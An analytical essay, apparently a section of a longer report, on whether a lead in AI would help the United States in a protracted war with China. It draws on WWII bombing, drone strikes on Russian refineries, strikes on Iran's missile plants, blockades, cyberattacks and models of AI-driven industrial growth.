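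RAND's *Thinking Through Protracted War with China* (2025) explores ways a war could last longer than in the scenarios military planners normally use. It has nine scenarios, according to Taipei Times (2025). In one, China blockades and invades Taiwan, the United States intervenes, and both suffer catastrophic losses but neither can win. The report shows that such a war is plausible but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

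Most historical evidence for long wars comes from before 1945, when no government risked nuclear destruction by fighting on. Russia's war in Ukraine has lasted nearly five years, but only one side has nuclear weapons. So we can't tell from history whether two nuclear powers would fight each other for years.

### If the first blow fails

A failed attack can prolong a war by leaving both sides unable to win and unwilling to give up. Suppose the invasion goes as it did in most of the CSIS games. China has lost much of its landing fleet and can't try again soon. The United States has fired its best missiles and lost two aircraft carriers, so it can't force China to make peace. CSIS's summary warns that failure might destabilise Communist Party rule, which would give Chinese leaders a strong personal reason to keep fighting. They could continue with missiles, drones and a blockade while the shipyards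 built another fleet.

Germany's plan to defeat France in about six weeks failed in September 1914, and the First World War lasted another four years. Russia failed to take Kyiv in the spring of 2022 and then switched to a war of attrition. Japan lost four aircraft carriers at Midway in June 1942 and fought for three more years, while American yards built ships far faster than Japan could.

Japan went to war in 1941 assuming that the United States would need years to prepare a counterattack, and that Japan could fortify its conquests in the meantime. In *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025), Freymann and Halem warn that China might make a similar mistake, or might correctly judge that it could outlast the United States. Either way, a government's beliefs about its rival's manufacturing capacity affect whether it starts a war, as well as whether it continues after a setback.

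### Getting weapons to the fighting

Production helps only if the weapons reach the forces that need them, and American weapons have much further to go than Chinese ones. Heritage estimates that a cargo ship needs 14 to 21 days to cross from the continental United States, and that Chinese attacks would cut deliveries by 20 to 50 percent. American warships can't yet reload their vertical launch tubes at sea, so a destroyer that has fired its missiles may have to sail for up to two weeks to reach a suitable port, spend two to five days reloading and then sail back. In Cancian and colleagues' scenario, only three of the 17 American surface warship groups are in the western Pacific when the war begins, and the others arrive over the next five weeks.

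Distance also reduces the value of starting stocks. In the earlier example, the leader had 12,000 missiles and the rival had 6,000. If only 5,000 of the leader's missiles were in the region on the first day, the rival would have more available.

Losing new missiles in transit hurts the larger producer more, because its advantage consists of new production. If the leader loses 40 percent of its new missiles on the way, 300 a month arrive instead of 500, and the rival catches up at month 5 instead of month 6. If the rival loses 40 percent, 900 a month arrive instead of 1,500, and it doesn't catch up until month 15.

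China could deliver most of its weapons by train, because launchers on the mainland can fire missiles and long-range drones at Taiwan, Japan and American ships. But food, fuel and ammunition for Chinese troops on Taiwan would have to cross the strait under attack. In CSIS's war games, American submarines sank large numbers of Chinese landing and supply ships. China's factories would therefore be much more useful for a long bombardment or blockade than for a long ground campaign on the island.

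A blockade might also end before much of this production mattered. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. According to CSIS's *Report Launch* for *Lights Out?*, a set of war games about a blockade, Taiwan's coal would run out in week 9 if no ships got through. Electricity production would fall to 20 percent of normal, enough only for emergency services. If Taiwan gave in at that point, neither side's factories would have had time to matter much. If convoys or reserves kept the power on, the contest would depend on shipping and repairs and could last many months.

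The country with the larger economy would not necessarily fight for longer. Gompert and colleagues estimated that a year of severe war would shrink China's economy by 25 to 35 percent and America's by 5 to 10 percent, mainly because China depends more on trade through the war zone. But China would be fighting for territory it regards as its own, while American voters would be asked to accept heavy losses for an island thousands of miles away. Political will is harder to estimate than economic damage, but it may decide when the war ends.

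### Which side gains from time?

The AI leader does best in the first weeks of a war, as long as it has already built its better weapons and placed them within reach. At the end of 2026 the United States has the stronger AI but is short of several key missiles, so it would benefit less from its lead in an early war than in one after 2030.

The rival's best period starts when its extra output reaches the fighting and ends when output from the leader's new plants does too. CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* says that expanding a missile factory can take 18 to 24 months. Suppose the leader in the earlier example opens new plants at month 24 and then builds 3,000 missiles a month. The rival is 18,000 missiles ahead when the plants open, and the leader needs another 12 months to close the gap, so the rival leads in total supply from month 6 to month 36.

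After that, a long war could favour the leader again, because it would have had time to manufacture the weapons its AI designed, and allies such as Japan and South Korea would have had time to convert their industries to war production. CSIS quotes the historian Paul Kennedy's finding that the side with the stronger productive base has repeatedly won long great-power wars, and notes that coalitions usually fight such wars. Together, the United States and its allies manufacture more than China by value. But over those years the rival would also improve its AI and could expand its factories, so this second reversal is much less certain than the first.

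How soon production would put China ahead also depends on the weapon. China could make half a million small drones a month, and the United States has no large stock of them, so China would lead almost from the first day. In long-range missiles, China might pull ahead after several months, depending on the size of its existing stocks, which nobody outside China can count. The United States has 53 attack submarines and builds fewer than two a year, so any plausible war would end before new construction changed the undersea balance.

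## Can an enemy's industrial base be destroyed?

A rival with more factories gains strength as a war goes on, so the country leading in AI has a reason to attack those factories early. Air forces have tried to destroy enemy industry since the Second World War, but they have usually found it much easier to damage a plant than to keep it shut.

### Ball bearings, oil and railways

The Allied bombing of Germany is the best-documented case. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) inspected several hundred German plants, cities and areas, collected production records and questioned almost all the surviving leaders.

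In 1943, American planners chose ball bearings as a target because German war production couldn't do without them and about half came from plants around Schweinfurt. On 17 August, 200 bombers hit those plants, and their September output fell to 35 percent of the pre-raid level. The Americans lost 36 bombers that day and 62 out of 228 in a second raid on 14 October. They couldn't sustain such losses, so they left Schweinfurt alone for four months. Germany used the time to spread production over more sites and redesign equipment to take other kinds of bearing. It also had large stocks, and the bombs had damaged buildings much more than the machine tools inside them. By autumn 1944 output had recovered fully, and the US Strategic Bombing Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production.

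The attack on oil went very differently. Germany made all its aviation fuel in synthetic plants, and from May 1944 the Allies bombed them repeatedly. Their output fell from 316,000 tons a month to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Germany put up to 350,000 people to work on repairs, dispersal and new underground plants. At Leuna, the largest plant, workers restarted production about ten days after the first raid and within two or three days of some later ones, so it took 22 attacks over a year to hold average output to 9 percent of capacity. The oil plants also supplied ingredients for explosives, and by the end of the war Germany was filling shells partly with rock salt. Early in 1945, Soviet forces overran 1,200 German tanks that had gathered to stop their advance but had run out of fuel.

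The survey considered the attack on transport the decisive blow to the German economy. Railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars a week in August 1944 but only 214,000 in early March 1945. Factories ran short of parts and then of coal, which powered most of German industry.

Oil and railways were better targets partly because so many other industries depended on them, and partly because Germany couldn't divide a synthetic fuel plant among dozens of workshops. By spring 1944, Allied long-range fighters had also broken the German air force, so bombers could return to a plant as soon as workers repaired it. Schweinfurt might have stayed shut too if the Americans had been able to bomb it every two weeks.

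### Why output can rise under bombing

In 1944 the German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft, up from 15,596 in 1942, even though Allied bombers hit every known aircraft plant in Germany that winter and spring. The industry had a lot of spare capacity when the heavy raids began, and much of German industry was still working only one shift. Managers moved undamaged machines into small units that bombers could rarely find, cut the number of aircraft types and used up stocks of parts.

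These responses had drawbacks. Dispersing industry made the attacks on the railways more damaging, because parts had to move between sites. Stocks run out, and a factory can add a second shift only once.

Rising output doesn't show that bombing had no effect, because output might have risen faster without it. Suppose a country makes 1,000 aircraft a month and plans to increase that by 5 percent every month. After a year it would make about 1,800 a month. If bombing reduces that by a fifth, it makes about 1,440, which is still 44 percent more than at the start.

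The historian Adam Tooze makes an argument of this kind in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006). German arms output grew by more than 5 percent a month from early 1942 to mid-1943, then barely grew until early 1944. Tooze attributes this mainly to British raids on the Ruhr, which disrupted supplies of steel and components. The survey had concluded that city raids before autumn 1944 did not substantially affect war production, largely on the grounds that output kept rising and bombed cities recovered within weeks. Tooze's comparison of output with its earlier growth is a better test, though it depends on how long output could have kept growing at that rate.

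Phillips O'Brien argues in *How the War Was Won* (2015) that Allied air and sea power destroyed more German and Japanese equipment than land battles did, much of it before it reached the front. The survey's figures give this some support. German fighter deliveries peaked at 3,375 in September 1944, but only a minority of the new aircraft appeared in combat. The investigators could not establish whether the rest had crashed on delivery flights, burned on airfields, lacked fuel and pilots, or existed only in the production statistics.

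The political scientist Robert Pape is more sceptical. *Bombing to Win* (1996) argues that bombing civilians rarely makes a government surrender, and that bombing industry matters only in long wars of attrition, because armies can fight for months with the equipment they already have. The survey called air power decisive, but it also found that the full effects of Germany's economic collapse had not reached the front when Allied armies overran it. This timing is discouraging for a leader in AI that hopes to cancel its rival's production advantage, because the Allies needed about a year of heavy attacks after winning control of the air, against an enemy that was also fighting large armies on two sides.

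### Russian refineries since 2025

Ukraine's campaign against Russian refineries tests whether drones can do what heavy bombers did to German oil. Vakulenko (2025), in *Have Ukrainian Drones Really Knocked Out 38% of Russia’s Oil Refining Capacity?*, explains that early estimates exaggerated the damage. The 38 percent figure counted the full capacity of every refinery that Ukraine hit in August and September 2025, though many were damaged only partly or briefly. The Volgograd refinery, for instance, was fully working again 11 days after an attack. Russia also had idle units to bring into use, because it has a nominal refining capacity of 327 million tons of oil a year but refines at most about 270 million.

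Later attacks did more damage. In the table below, the figures for 2025 and spring 2026 come from Vakulenko's 2025 article and *Russian Oil Sector Battered but Not Broken by Ukrainian Air Attacks* (Vakulenko, 2026). Vakulenko also gave the July gasoline estimate, in a debate in Meduza's *Is Russia’s fuel crisis a temporary squeeze* (2026). The November figures come from Reuters' oil industry sources, as reported in Meduza's *Ukrainian drone attacks have cut the amount of oil Russia refines* (2026).

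| Period | Ukrainian attacks | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| August–September 2025 | 16 refineries hit, with 38% of capacity | Refining down by up to 9% |
| April–May 2026 | 26 attacks on refineries | Refining down by up to 13% |
| July 2026 | At least 26 refineries knocked out since January | Gasoline output 24–36% below March |
| November 2026 | 15 of the 35 largest refineries disrupted or halted | Refining down 45% since late October |

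Ukraine also attacked refineries 26 times in August and September 2025, so each attack in spring 2026 seems to have done more harm. However, construction work at one large refinery accounts for part of the loss. By 1 December, Russia was making 43 percent less gasoline than it normally needs at that time of year, according to a RAND analyst's estimate in Charter'97's *Russia Is Short Of Every Other Liter Of Gasoline* (2026).

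The effect of drone strikes depends largely on which equipment they hit. In spring 2026 Ukraine began by attacking Russian export terminals and setting fire to storage tanks. Tanker departures halved for two weeks, but by late April seaborne crude exports were above their average for the previous three years. Ukraine then switched to refineries. *Running on empty* (Voloshin, 2026) reports that by August it was aiming at the units that are hardest to replace, such as compressors, and hitting repaired units again before output could return to normal. Of the 26 refineries that drones had knocked out between January and July, seven were still shut at the end of August.

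Repair times also grew. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Oil Refinery Unlikely to Resume Production Until 2027* (2026) reported that the capital's refinery would need at least six months for repairs. In 2020, its owners had replaced several processing units with two large ones close together, which made sense in peacetime but let drones disable the whole refinery in two attacks six days apart.

Even so, Russia recovered whenever the attacks eased. An energy ceasefire collapsed in October, Meduza reports, and at the end of that month refineries were processing about 700,000 tons a day, close to the 740,000 implied by Vakulenko's annual figure. This also suggests that the economic commentator Vyacheslav Shiryaev greatly overestimated the damage in August, when he said Ukraine had knocked out 65 to 70 percent of refining. Vakulenko had put the fall at 25 to 28 percent.

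The fuel shortage has not yet visibly reduced Russia's production of weapons. Russia launched more jet drones in the last full week of November than in a typical week of September, although refining had fallen by almost half. Unlike Germany in 1944, Russia normally exports more than half of its oil products, so it can cut exports and ration civilian fuel before the army runs short.

### Arms plants in Russia and Ukraine

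Ukraine has also attacked weapons factories. On 4 December 2026 its drones struck the Sverdlov explosives plant in Dzerzhinsk, at least the third attack there this year. The plant makes explosives that no other Russian factory produces, according to *One Russian plant makes explosives no other factory in the country does* (Zoria, 2026). That makes it a better target than a drone assembly line, because Russia can't easily shift the work elsewhere. But Ukraine reported explosions and a fire without assessing the damage, according to *Ukraine strikes one of Russia’s largest explosives manufacturers* (James, 2026). The repeated attacks suggest that the earlier ones didn't close the plant for long. In August, Ukrainian cruise missiles hit the factory in Samara that builds Russia's Soyuz rockets. They may have done significant damage but probably achieved only part of what Ukraine wanted, according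 to *An analysis of Ukraine’s missile strike on the Progress rocket factory* (Hendrickx, 2026).

Small warheads are one reason for such modest results. An analyst quoted in IntelliNews' *How effective are Ukraine’s drone strikes at destroying Russian refinery production?* points out that six hits with 50 kilograms of explosive do much less damage than one hit with 300. Most drones also never reach their targets. Vakulenko reported in June that the Ukrainian company Firepoint was making about 100 FP-1 attack drones a day and that about 10 percent got through.

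Russia has heavier missiles than Ukraine, but Ukraine's drone makers give it few good targets. Hundreds of companies build drones, many in small rented workshops, and larger firms divide the work among several sites. A missile that hits one site might destroy a few weeks of one company's output. Nobody has published a reliable count of the losses, but they have not stopped the industry from growing quickly.

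Large civilian plants are easier to shut than drone workshops. *Russian strikes close plant of Ukraine's biggest aid backer* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that strikes closed a German-invested wiring factory with 3,600 workers in Zhytomyr region. A firm that needs thousands of people and heavy machines under one roof is harder to hide.

### Iran's missile plants

The American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026 shows what a much stronger air force can do. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets and destroyed 80 percent of Iran's air defences, according to Space War. In April, General Dan Caine, the highest-ranking American officer, said in remarks carried by Joint Base San Antonio that the attackers had struck about 90 percent of Iran's weapons factories, including every one that made Shahed drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Iran could no longer build missiles or drones.

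Iran restarted some drone production during the ceasefire that followed. An American official told CNN that Iran had beaten every intelligence agency estimate of how long its recovery would take, according to *War leader's rosy Iran testimony just got undercut* (Raw Story). *Iran is producing ballistic missiles again* (Mancini, 2026) reports that by September Iran was assembling ballistic missiles at several underground sites, and had probably started in June. In November a Western official estimated that Iran was making up to 50 missiles a month, about half the prewar rate, according to *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026).

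The American claims counted factories attacked, which overstated the lost output, as it did with Russia's refineries. But the campaign halved missile production for more than half a year, a larger effect than the Schweinfurt raids had, and Iran's biggest missile plants were still out of action in November. Iran was building missiles from parts it had stockpiled before the war or could still buy abroad.

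Assembly recovered first because it needs little more than parts, tools and a protected hall. Solid rocket fuel requires specialised plants, and the attackers hit several, including Khojir and Shahroud, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. In August FDD found no significant public evidence that Iran had rebuilt those plants or duplicated them underground. If that is still true, output could fall again as stocks run down. Lamson (2026), in *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, also expects a difficult recovery.

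### How many Chinese plants could the leader keep shut?

A simple formula shows how repair and air defence limit a campaign of this kind:

plants kept shut = missiles fired per month × share that get through × months to repair ÷ hits needed to close a plant

Suppose the leader fires 300 missiles a month, half get through, each plant takes five hits to close, and repairs take two months. The leader then keeps 60 plants shut. If repairs take only two weeks, it keeps 15 shut, and if they take six months, 180. Switching to cheap drones may not keep more plants shut. If the leader launches 3,000 drones a month, 10 percent get through, each plant takes ten hits to close, and repairs take two weeks, it again keeps 15 shut.

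Closing 60 plants of one type would be devastating if the rival had 80 of them, but would hardly matter if it had several thousand. China has roughly half a million industrial firms with annual sales above 20 million yuan, or about $3 million. Most make nothing an army needs, but motors, circuit boards and plastic frames come from so many factories that attacking them one by one would be hopeless. Explosives, solid rocket fuel, jet engines and submarines come from far fewer plants, whose equipment takes longer to replace. The leader could therefore do more damage to China's production of advanced missiles than to its production of drones, where China's advantage in numbers is greatest. Drone warheads are an exception, because their explosives come from those specialised plants too.

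Better AI could improve several terms in the formula. It could plan routes around air defences and search satellite images and trade records for a single supplier that dozens of factories depend on. The Allies lacked that kind of knowledge in 1943. They never made power stations a main target, partly because they thought Germany could switch electricity between regions. The survey later found that losing 45 large stations would have cut capacity by almost 40 percent. But China makes many of the world's transformers and could repair its grid sooner than most countries. An attack on the grid would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps.

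Air defences are a larger obstacle. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) recounts that Israel claimed full control of the air over Iran within days in June 2025. China has many more modern radars, missiles and fighters, so American forces might have to rely for months on long-range missiles that they would also need against ships and airfields. The American-led coalition used about 5,200 munitions in its first four days against Iran, according to FPRI's *Over 5000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026). Six months of the hypothetical campaign above would take 1,800 missiles, more than half of the prewar Tomahawk stock. A country leading in AI would therefore need a fairly large industrial base of its own to destroy a rival's large one.

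China also has room to move production. Under a programme called the Third Front, Mao's government built arms factories in the mountainous interior from 1964 so that they would survive an American or Soviet attack. But shipyards can't move, and China's largest are on the coast. If the war were over Taiwan, the leader might gain more from following O'Brien's logic and attacking the ships and ports a landing would depend on.

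### Retaliation against American industry

Attacks on Chinese factories would invite attacks on American ones, and any campaign deep inside China would risk nuclear retaliation. These dangers could lead both governments to avoid attacking each other's home territory. Such restraint would favour the side with more factories, because its production would continue undisturbed.

Most American plants are beyond the range of China's conventional missiles, but distance gives less protection than it used to. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack bombers at bases thousands of kilometres from the front. American military production is also concentrated, so losing one key site could matter more than losing a hundred Chinese motor factories. Two companies build all the Navy's nuclear submarines, and a single plant makes nearly all the RDX, a powerful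 military explosive, that American forces use.

Data centres are large, easy to find and built without protection against attack. Their cooling equipment and transformers often stand outdoors, and transformers are already slow to replace. An attacker would still have to hit many sites to remove most of America's computing power, and companies can keep copies of their models elsewhere. Drones already at the front would keep working because their guidance software runs on board. The damage would mainly affect research and planning, where AI gives the leader its greatest advantage.

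### Would a blockade work better?

A navy can stop a factory by cutting off its materials, without attacking the factory itself. By August 1945 American submarines, aircraft and mines had destroyed most of Japan's merchant fleet. The survey's 1946 report on Japan estimated that the loss of imports would have cut war production to 40 to 50 percent below its 1944 peak even if no bombs had fallen on Japanese cities or factories.

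China is much less exposed. It has land borders with 14 countries, generates most of its electricity from its own coal, wind and sunlight, and makes most drone parts itself. But it imports about 70 percent of its crude oil, mostly by sea. If a blockade stopped all shipments by sea, domestic wells and pipelines from Russia and Kazakhstan would still provide about a third of normal supply. The government could reserve that oil for the army and essential transport, and add to it from its stockpiles. Losing iron ore imports would harm shipbuilding more than drone production, because drones use little steel.

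Iran needs foreign parts and fuel ingredients, so a blockade complements bombing. Kasapoğlu argues in *Between Attrition and Adaptation* that disrupting foreign supply will matter as much as destroying factories. A blockade of China would mostly damage the civilian economy, through lost exports as well as lost imports. It would carry less risk of nuclear war than bombing the mainland, and the leader could lift it as part of a settlement. But it would take many months to work, and China's wartime production would grow in the meantime.

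### Cyberattacks on factories

Cyberattacks don't use up missiles and can reach plants far inland. They can stop large manufacturers, but recovery usually takes days or weeks. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, and engineers restored it within hours by operating switches manually. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 halted production for about five weeks.

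Damage lasts longer when an attack breaks machines as well as computers. The Stuxnet program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and was soon enriching more uranium than before. Such attacks are also hard to repeat, because the victim learns which weakness the attacker used and can fix it.

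Better AI would help an attacker find weaknesses faster and study many different factories at once, work that used to take scarce experts months for each target. It would also help a defender find and repair the same weaknesses, but factories are slow to make repairs because they keep control systems for decades and have to stop production to update them. In the first weeks of a war, an AI lead of several months would therefore probably favour the attacker. Later, the defender could disconnect its most important plants, run some machines by hand and replace the weakest equipment.

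The value of such an attack depends on its timing. A five-week stoppage while an invasion fleet is waiting for ammunition could decide a battle. Over a two-year war, the same stoppage would reduce a factory's output by about 5 percent.

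## Could AI close the manufacturing gap by itself?

Bombing, blockade and sabotage would all take months to weaken a large industrial base. The leader in AI could instead try to build a bigger one. The size of a country's workforce has always limited how much it can make, because factories can't make workers. If AI could control robots well enough to build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations they depend on, that limit would disappear. The very fast growth that might follow, which researchers call an industrial explosion, could wipe out the rival's advantage in production.

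### From directed workers to robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages of such growth in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies how advanced AI might change the world.

In the stage Davidson and Hadshar call AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work. They wear phones or similar devices with cameras and microphones, and AI tells each of them how to do the job better. AI also reorganises production lines and coordinates large projects. This could begin early because it doesn't require better robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers become about twice as productive, better organisation triples what firms produce, and the number of manual workers doubles as AI takes over office jobs. Multiplying these gains gives 12, which they round to "about 10X".

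Tenfold is probably too high. The best workers often work at the best firms, so multiplying those two gains counts some of the benefit twice. Twice as many workers would also need more machines and materials. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses much smaller differences between plants in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of technical posts. A plant at the 90th percentile produces roughly 50 percent more from the same inputs than an average one, and Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap between good and bad plants. Even if better organisation raised output by the full 50 percent, the total gain would be sixfold.

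A sixfold gain would still be far larger than the current manufacturing gap between the United States and China, but both countries could achieve it, because telling a worker how to fit a bearing probably doesn't require the strongest model. If the leader's better AI raised its output eightfold and the rival's AI raised its output sixfold, a rival that started with 1.6 times the leader's output would still have 1.2 times as much.

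Once robots can do all the physical work, they can also make more robots. No single machine would copy itself. A whole network of factories would make the parts for the machines that make the parts, and the network as a whole would grow. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, and they reach that figure in two ways:

- American manufacturing produces goods worth about half of its physical capital each year, so it could replace that capital in about two years. They expect AI management to cut this to a year or less.
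- A $100,000 robot that works day and night could do $240,000 worth of work a year, and so pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly is expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour in place of engineers and managers brings it back to about one.

These are rough calculations, and at one point Davidson and Hadshar give the initial doubling time as a few years instead. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. In the final stage they describe, which is nanotechnology, very small machines could multiply in days or weeks, as fruit flies do. This stage is too speculative to use in judging a war between existing states.

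### Binder's input-output calculation

Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) makes a more detailed estimate from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The row for aluminium, for instance, might show how much of it aircraft makers buy. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points.

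Binder uses the American tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set, which cover 402 industries. Other government data show what machines and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. If nobody consumes anything, all output has three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the annual output of every industry. For each dollar of output, A gives the materials and parts used up, D gives the equipment that wears out, and K gives the stock of machines and buildings required. The growth rate of the fastest-growing mix of industries is g, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find that mix. Suppose $100 worth of machines and buildings yields $70 of output a year after the cost of materials and wear, and that $70 all goes into new machines and buildings. Then g is 0.7, and output doubles in about a year.

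Binder adds robots and data centres as two extra industries. A robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. A computer server replaces more than a hundred workers' brains. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives these results:

| Assumptions | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Factories keep their present hours | 1.2 years |
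| Present hours, robots and computing cost ten times as much | 2.1 years |
| Factories run around the clock | 0.9 years |
| Around the clock, with construction delays and costlier mining and energy | 1.2 years |
| The same, with consumers receiving part of the output | 2.2 years |

The table shows that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would nearly double the economy's doubling time. Binder writes in the August essay that such a rise would not significantly affect growth, but the delay would matter a great deal in a race. Growth would also depend on energy, because cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. With solar or nuclear power at the costs Binder projects for 2030, output would double about every year and a half.

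Binder suspects the true rate would be faster, because today's production methods suit human workers and high wages. A robot economy doesn't need offices or driver's cabs, and it could go back to older methods that used more labour and less machinery, such as those of a 1947 steel mill. With such changes, Binder gets doubling times of four to eight months without any new technology. Construction delays would then slow growth by a larger proportion. In a simple version of the model, a six-month wait before new machines start work stretches a 12-month doubling time to about 16 months, and a six-month doubling time to more than nine.

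All these figures depend on AI that can do any work a person can, at a competitive cost. Binder wrote in August that current systems were not close to that. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

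Some tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers whom robots replaced elsewhere could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That works for tasks most people can learn, but less well for one like aligning the mirrors in a chipmaking machine, which a former cashier couldn't take over for years. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced chips could well be the bottleneck, because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital that growth requires, so a country could make up for long lead times by building more chip plants. But a shortage in a small industry can still disrupt a large one, as a shortage of magnets did at Ford.

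### A slower start from today's economy

A doubling time of one year applies to an economy that already consists mostly of industries that make machines, metal and buildings. The United States would first have to build up those industries. To reach the fastest-growing mix, machinery would have to rise from 1.1 to 17.1 percent of American output, primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent.

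The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* simulates that change from the day AI can replace all labour, and keeps people's consumption from falling below its present level. Machinery and metal output double within months, because they start so small. Electricity takes longest among the essential industries, so Binder uses it to measure the economy as a whole. The table shows how many years it takes to reach each multiple of today's output:

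| Assumptions | Twice | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants keep their present hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Plants run around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Around the clock, half-year construction delay, half of output invested | 4.3 | 6.6 | – |

Taking apart houses, shops and offices for materials would save a few months at most, because people still need most of these buildings and little in them is useful in a factory.

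The leader could probably build weapons sooner than the growth of its electricity supply suggests. A missile plant needs machine tools more than it needs a bigger grid, and the stock of machine tools would grow early. But the government would have to choose between using those tools to make missiles and using them to make more tools. If the stock can double in a year, each tool used for missiles this year leaves one tool next year instead of two. A state that expected war within months would build weapons immediately. One that expected war in five years would have far more weapons by then if it built machine tools first, but it would be weaker in the meantime.

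China would start closer to the right mix. It makes more than half of the world's steel and about a third of its machine tools, and construction is a larger part of its economy. Binder also expects China's maximum growth rate to be somewhat higher than America's, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital, but could not find reliable data to test this. Results for other rich countries were similar to those for the United States.

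### Could anyone build the robots in time?

Binder's simulation has the United States passing 20 million robots in about the fourth year, and reaching hundreds of millions by the eighth if plants run around the clock. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, give figures to check this against. They work at Epoch AI and estimate world production in 2025 as follows:

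| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Output of humanoid robots is growing fastest, but from almost nothing, and most buyers want them for research or marketing rather than work. Output of robotic arms, which do much of the work in car and electronics factories, is growing the slowest in the table.

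Denain and Rivière then suppose that at the end of 2027 robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, and demand becomes practically unlimited. They compare this scenario with wartime production. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into a full industry, even with enormous government spending.

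Robot makers would first need factories. With unlimited money, a Chinese company could build one in six to nine months, but in most Western countries it would take two years or more. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, small gearboxes that let a fast, weak motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them, and the world's current output could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of them went to humanoids.

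Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. They assume that ordinary managers and workers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots, so very capable AI could exceed these figures after the first few waves of production.

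Binder considers the two forecasts broadly comparable, but Denain and Rivière's figures cover the whole world, while Binder's simulation covers only the United States. If world output reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and kept growing, the world might have 20 million humanoids by late 2031, four years after the breakthrough. The United States would have to build that many alone to keep to Binder's schedule. The country seems more likely to run a year or two late, unless other kinds of robot can do much of the work.

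Much of today's robot industry is also Chinese. China's Unitree has about 40 percent of the world market for four-legged robots, and Chinese manufacturers have cut their prices to less than a tenth of what the American pioneer Boston Dynamics charges. Suppliers, assemblers and customers are often in the same district, so they can try out changes quickly. Even if a software breakthrough in California made robots useful everywhere, China could probably produce more of them at first.

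### How much is a head start worth?

Suppose the leader begins automated growth h years before the rival, and each economy doubles its output every d years once it has begun. By the time the rival starts, the leader's output has grown by a factor of

2^(h/d)

After that both grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays constant. With a one-year doubling time, a two-year head start makes the leader's economy four times as large, the figure Binder gives. Chinese AI models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and a head start of that length makes the leader's economy only 1.5 times as large. That would not quite erase China's current lead of 1.6 to 1 in manufacturing value added.

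The next table turns the formula around and gives the head start, in months, that the leader would need to draw level:

| Rival's output at the start | Doubling every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times the leader's | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 times | 10 | 19 | 38 |
| 20 times | 26 | 52 | 104 |

A threefold gap takes about 1.6 years to close if output doubles every year. A 20-fold gap, which is plausible for small drones, takes more than four. The leader could close the drone gap sooner by moving machines over from other products.

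The slow start described above postpones the benefit. On Binder's figures for plants that run around the clock, if a rival starts 2.4 years after the leader and at the leader's original size, the leader already has twice the rival's electricity. After another 2.4 years, the leader has nearly four times as much, because it reaches the fast phase first.

A lead in AI also doesn't guarantee a head start in production. Suppose the rival will match the leader's AI in 12 months. If the leader then needs 24 months to build its first robot factories and the rival needs nine, the rival starts production at month 21, three months before the leader. If the leader instead converts car plants in eight months, it starts 13 months before the rival and roughly doubles its output in that time. But the rival can build its factories before its AI is ready. If both are ready at month 12, the leader's head start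 shrinks to four months, enough to raise output by only a quarter.

Even a substantial head start eventually runs out if the rival's economy grows faster. Suppose the leader's output doubles every 18 months, while the rival's doubles every 15 because it builds factories faster. The rival starts growing two years later, but from 1.6 times the output. By then the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.6, and the rival overtakes it again about five years later. The leader would be stronger in a war fought during those five years, but not in a later one.

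Growth may also speed up as robots get cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on learning curves in other industries, that the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. If a rival starts two years after the leader, with as many robots as the leader started with, the leader will have four times as many robots as the rival at that point and 32 times as many three years later.

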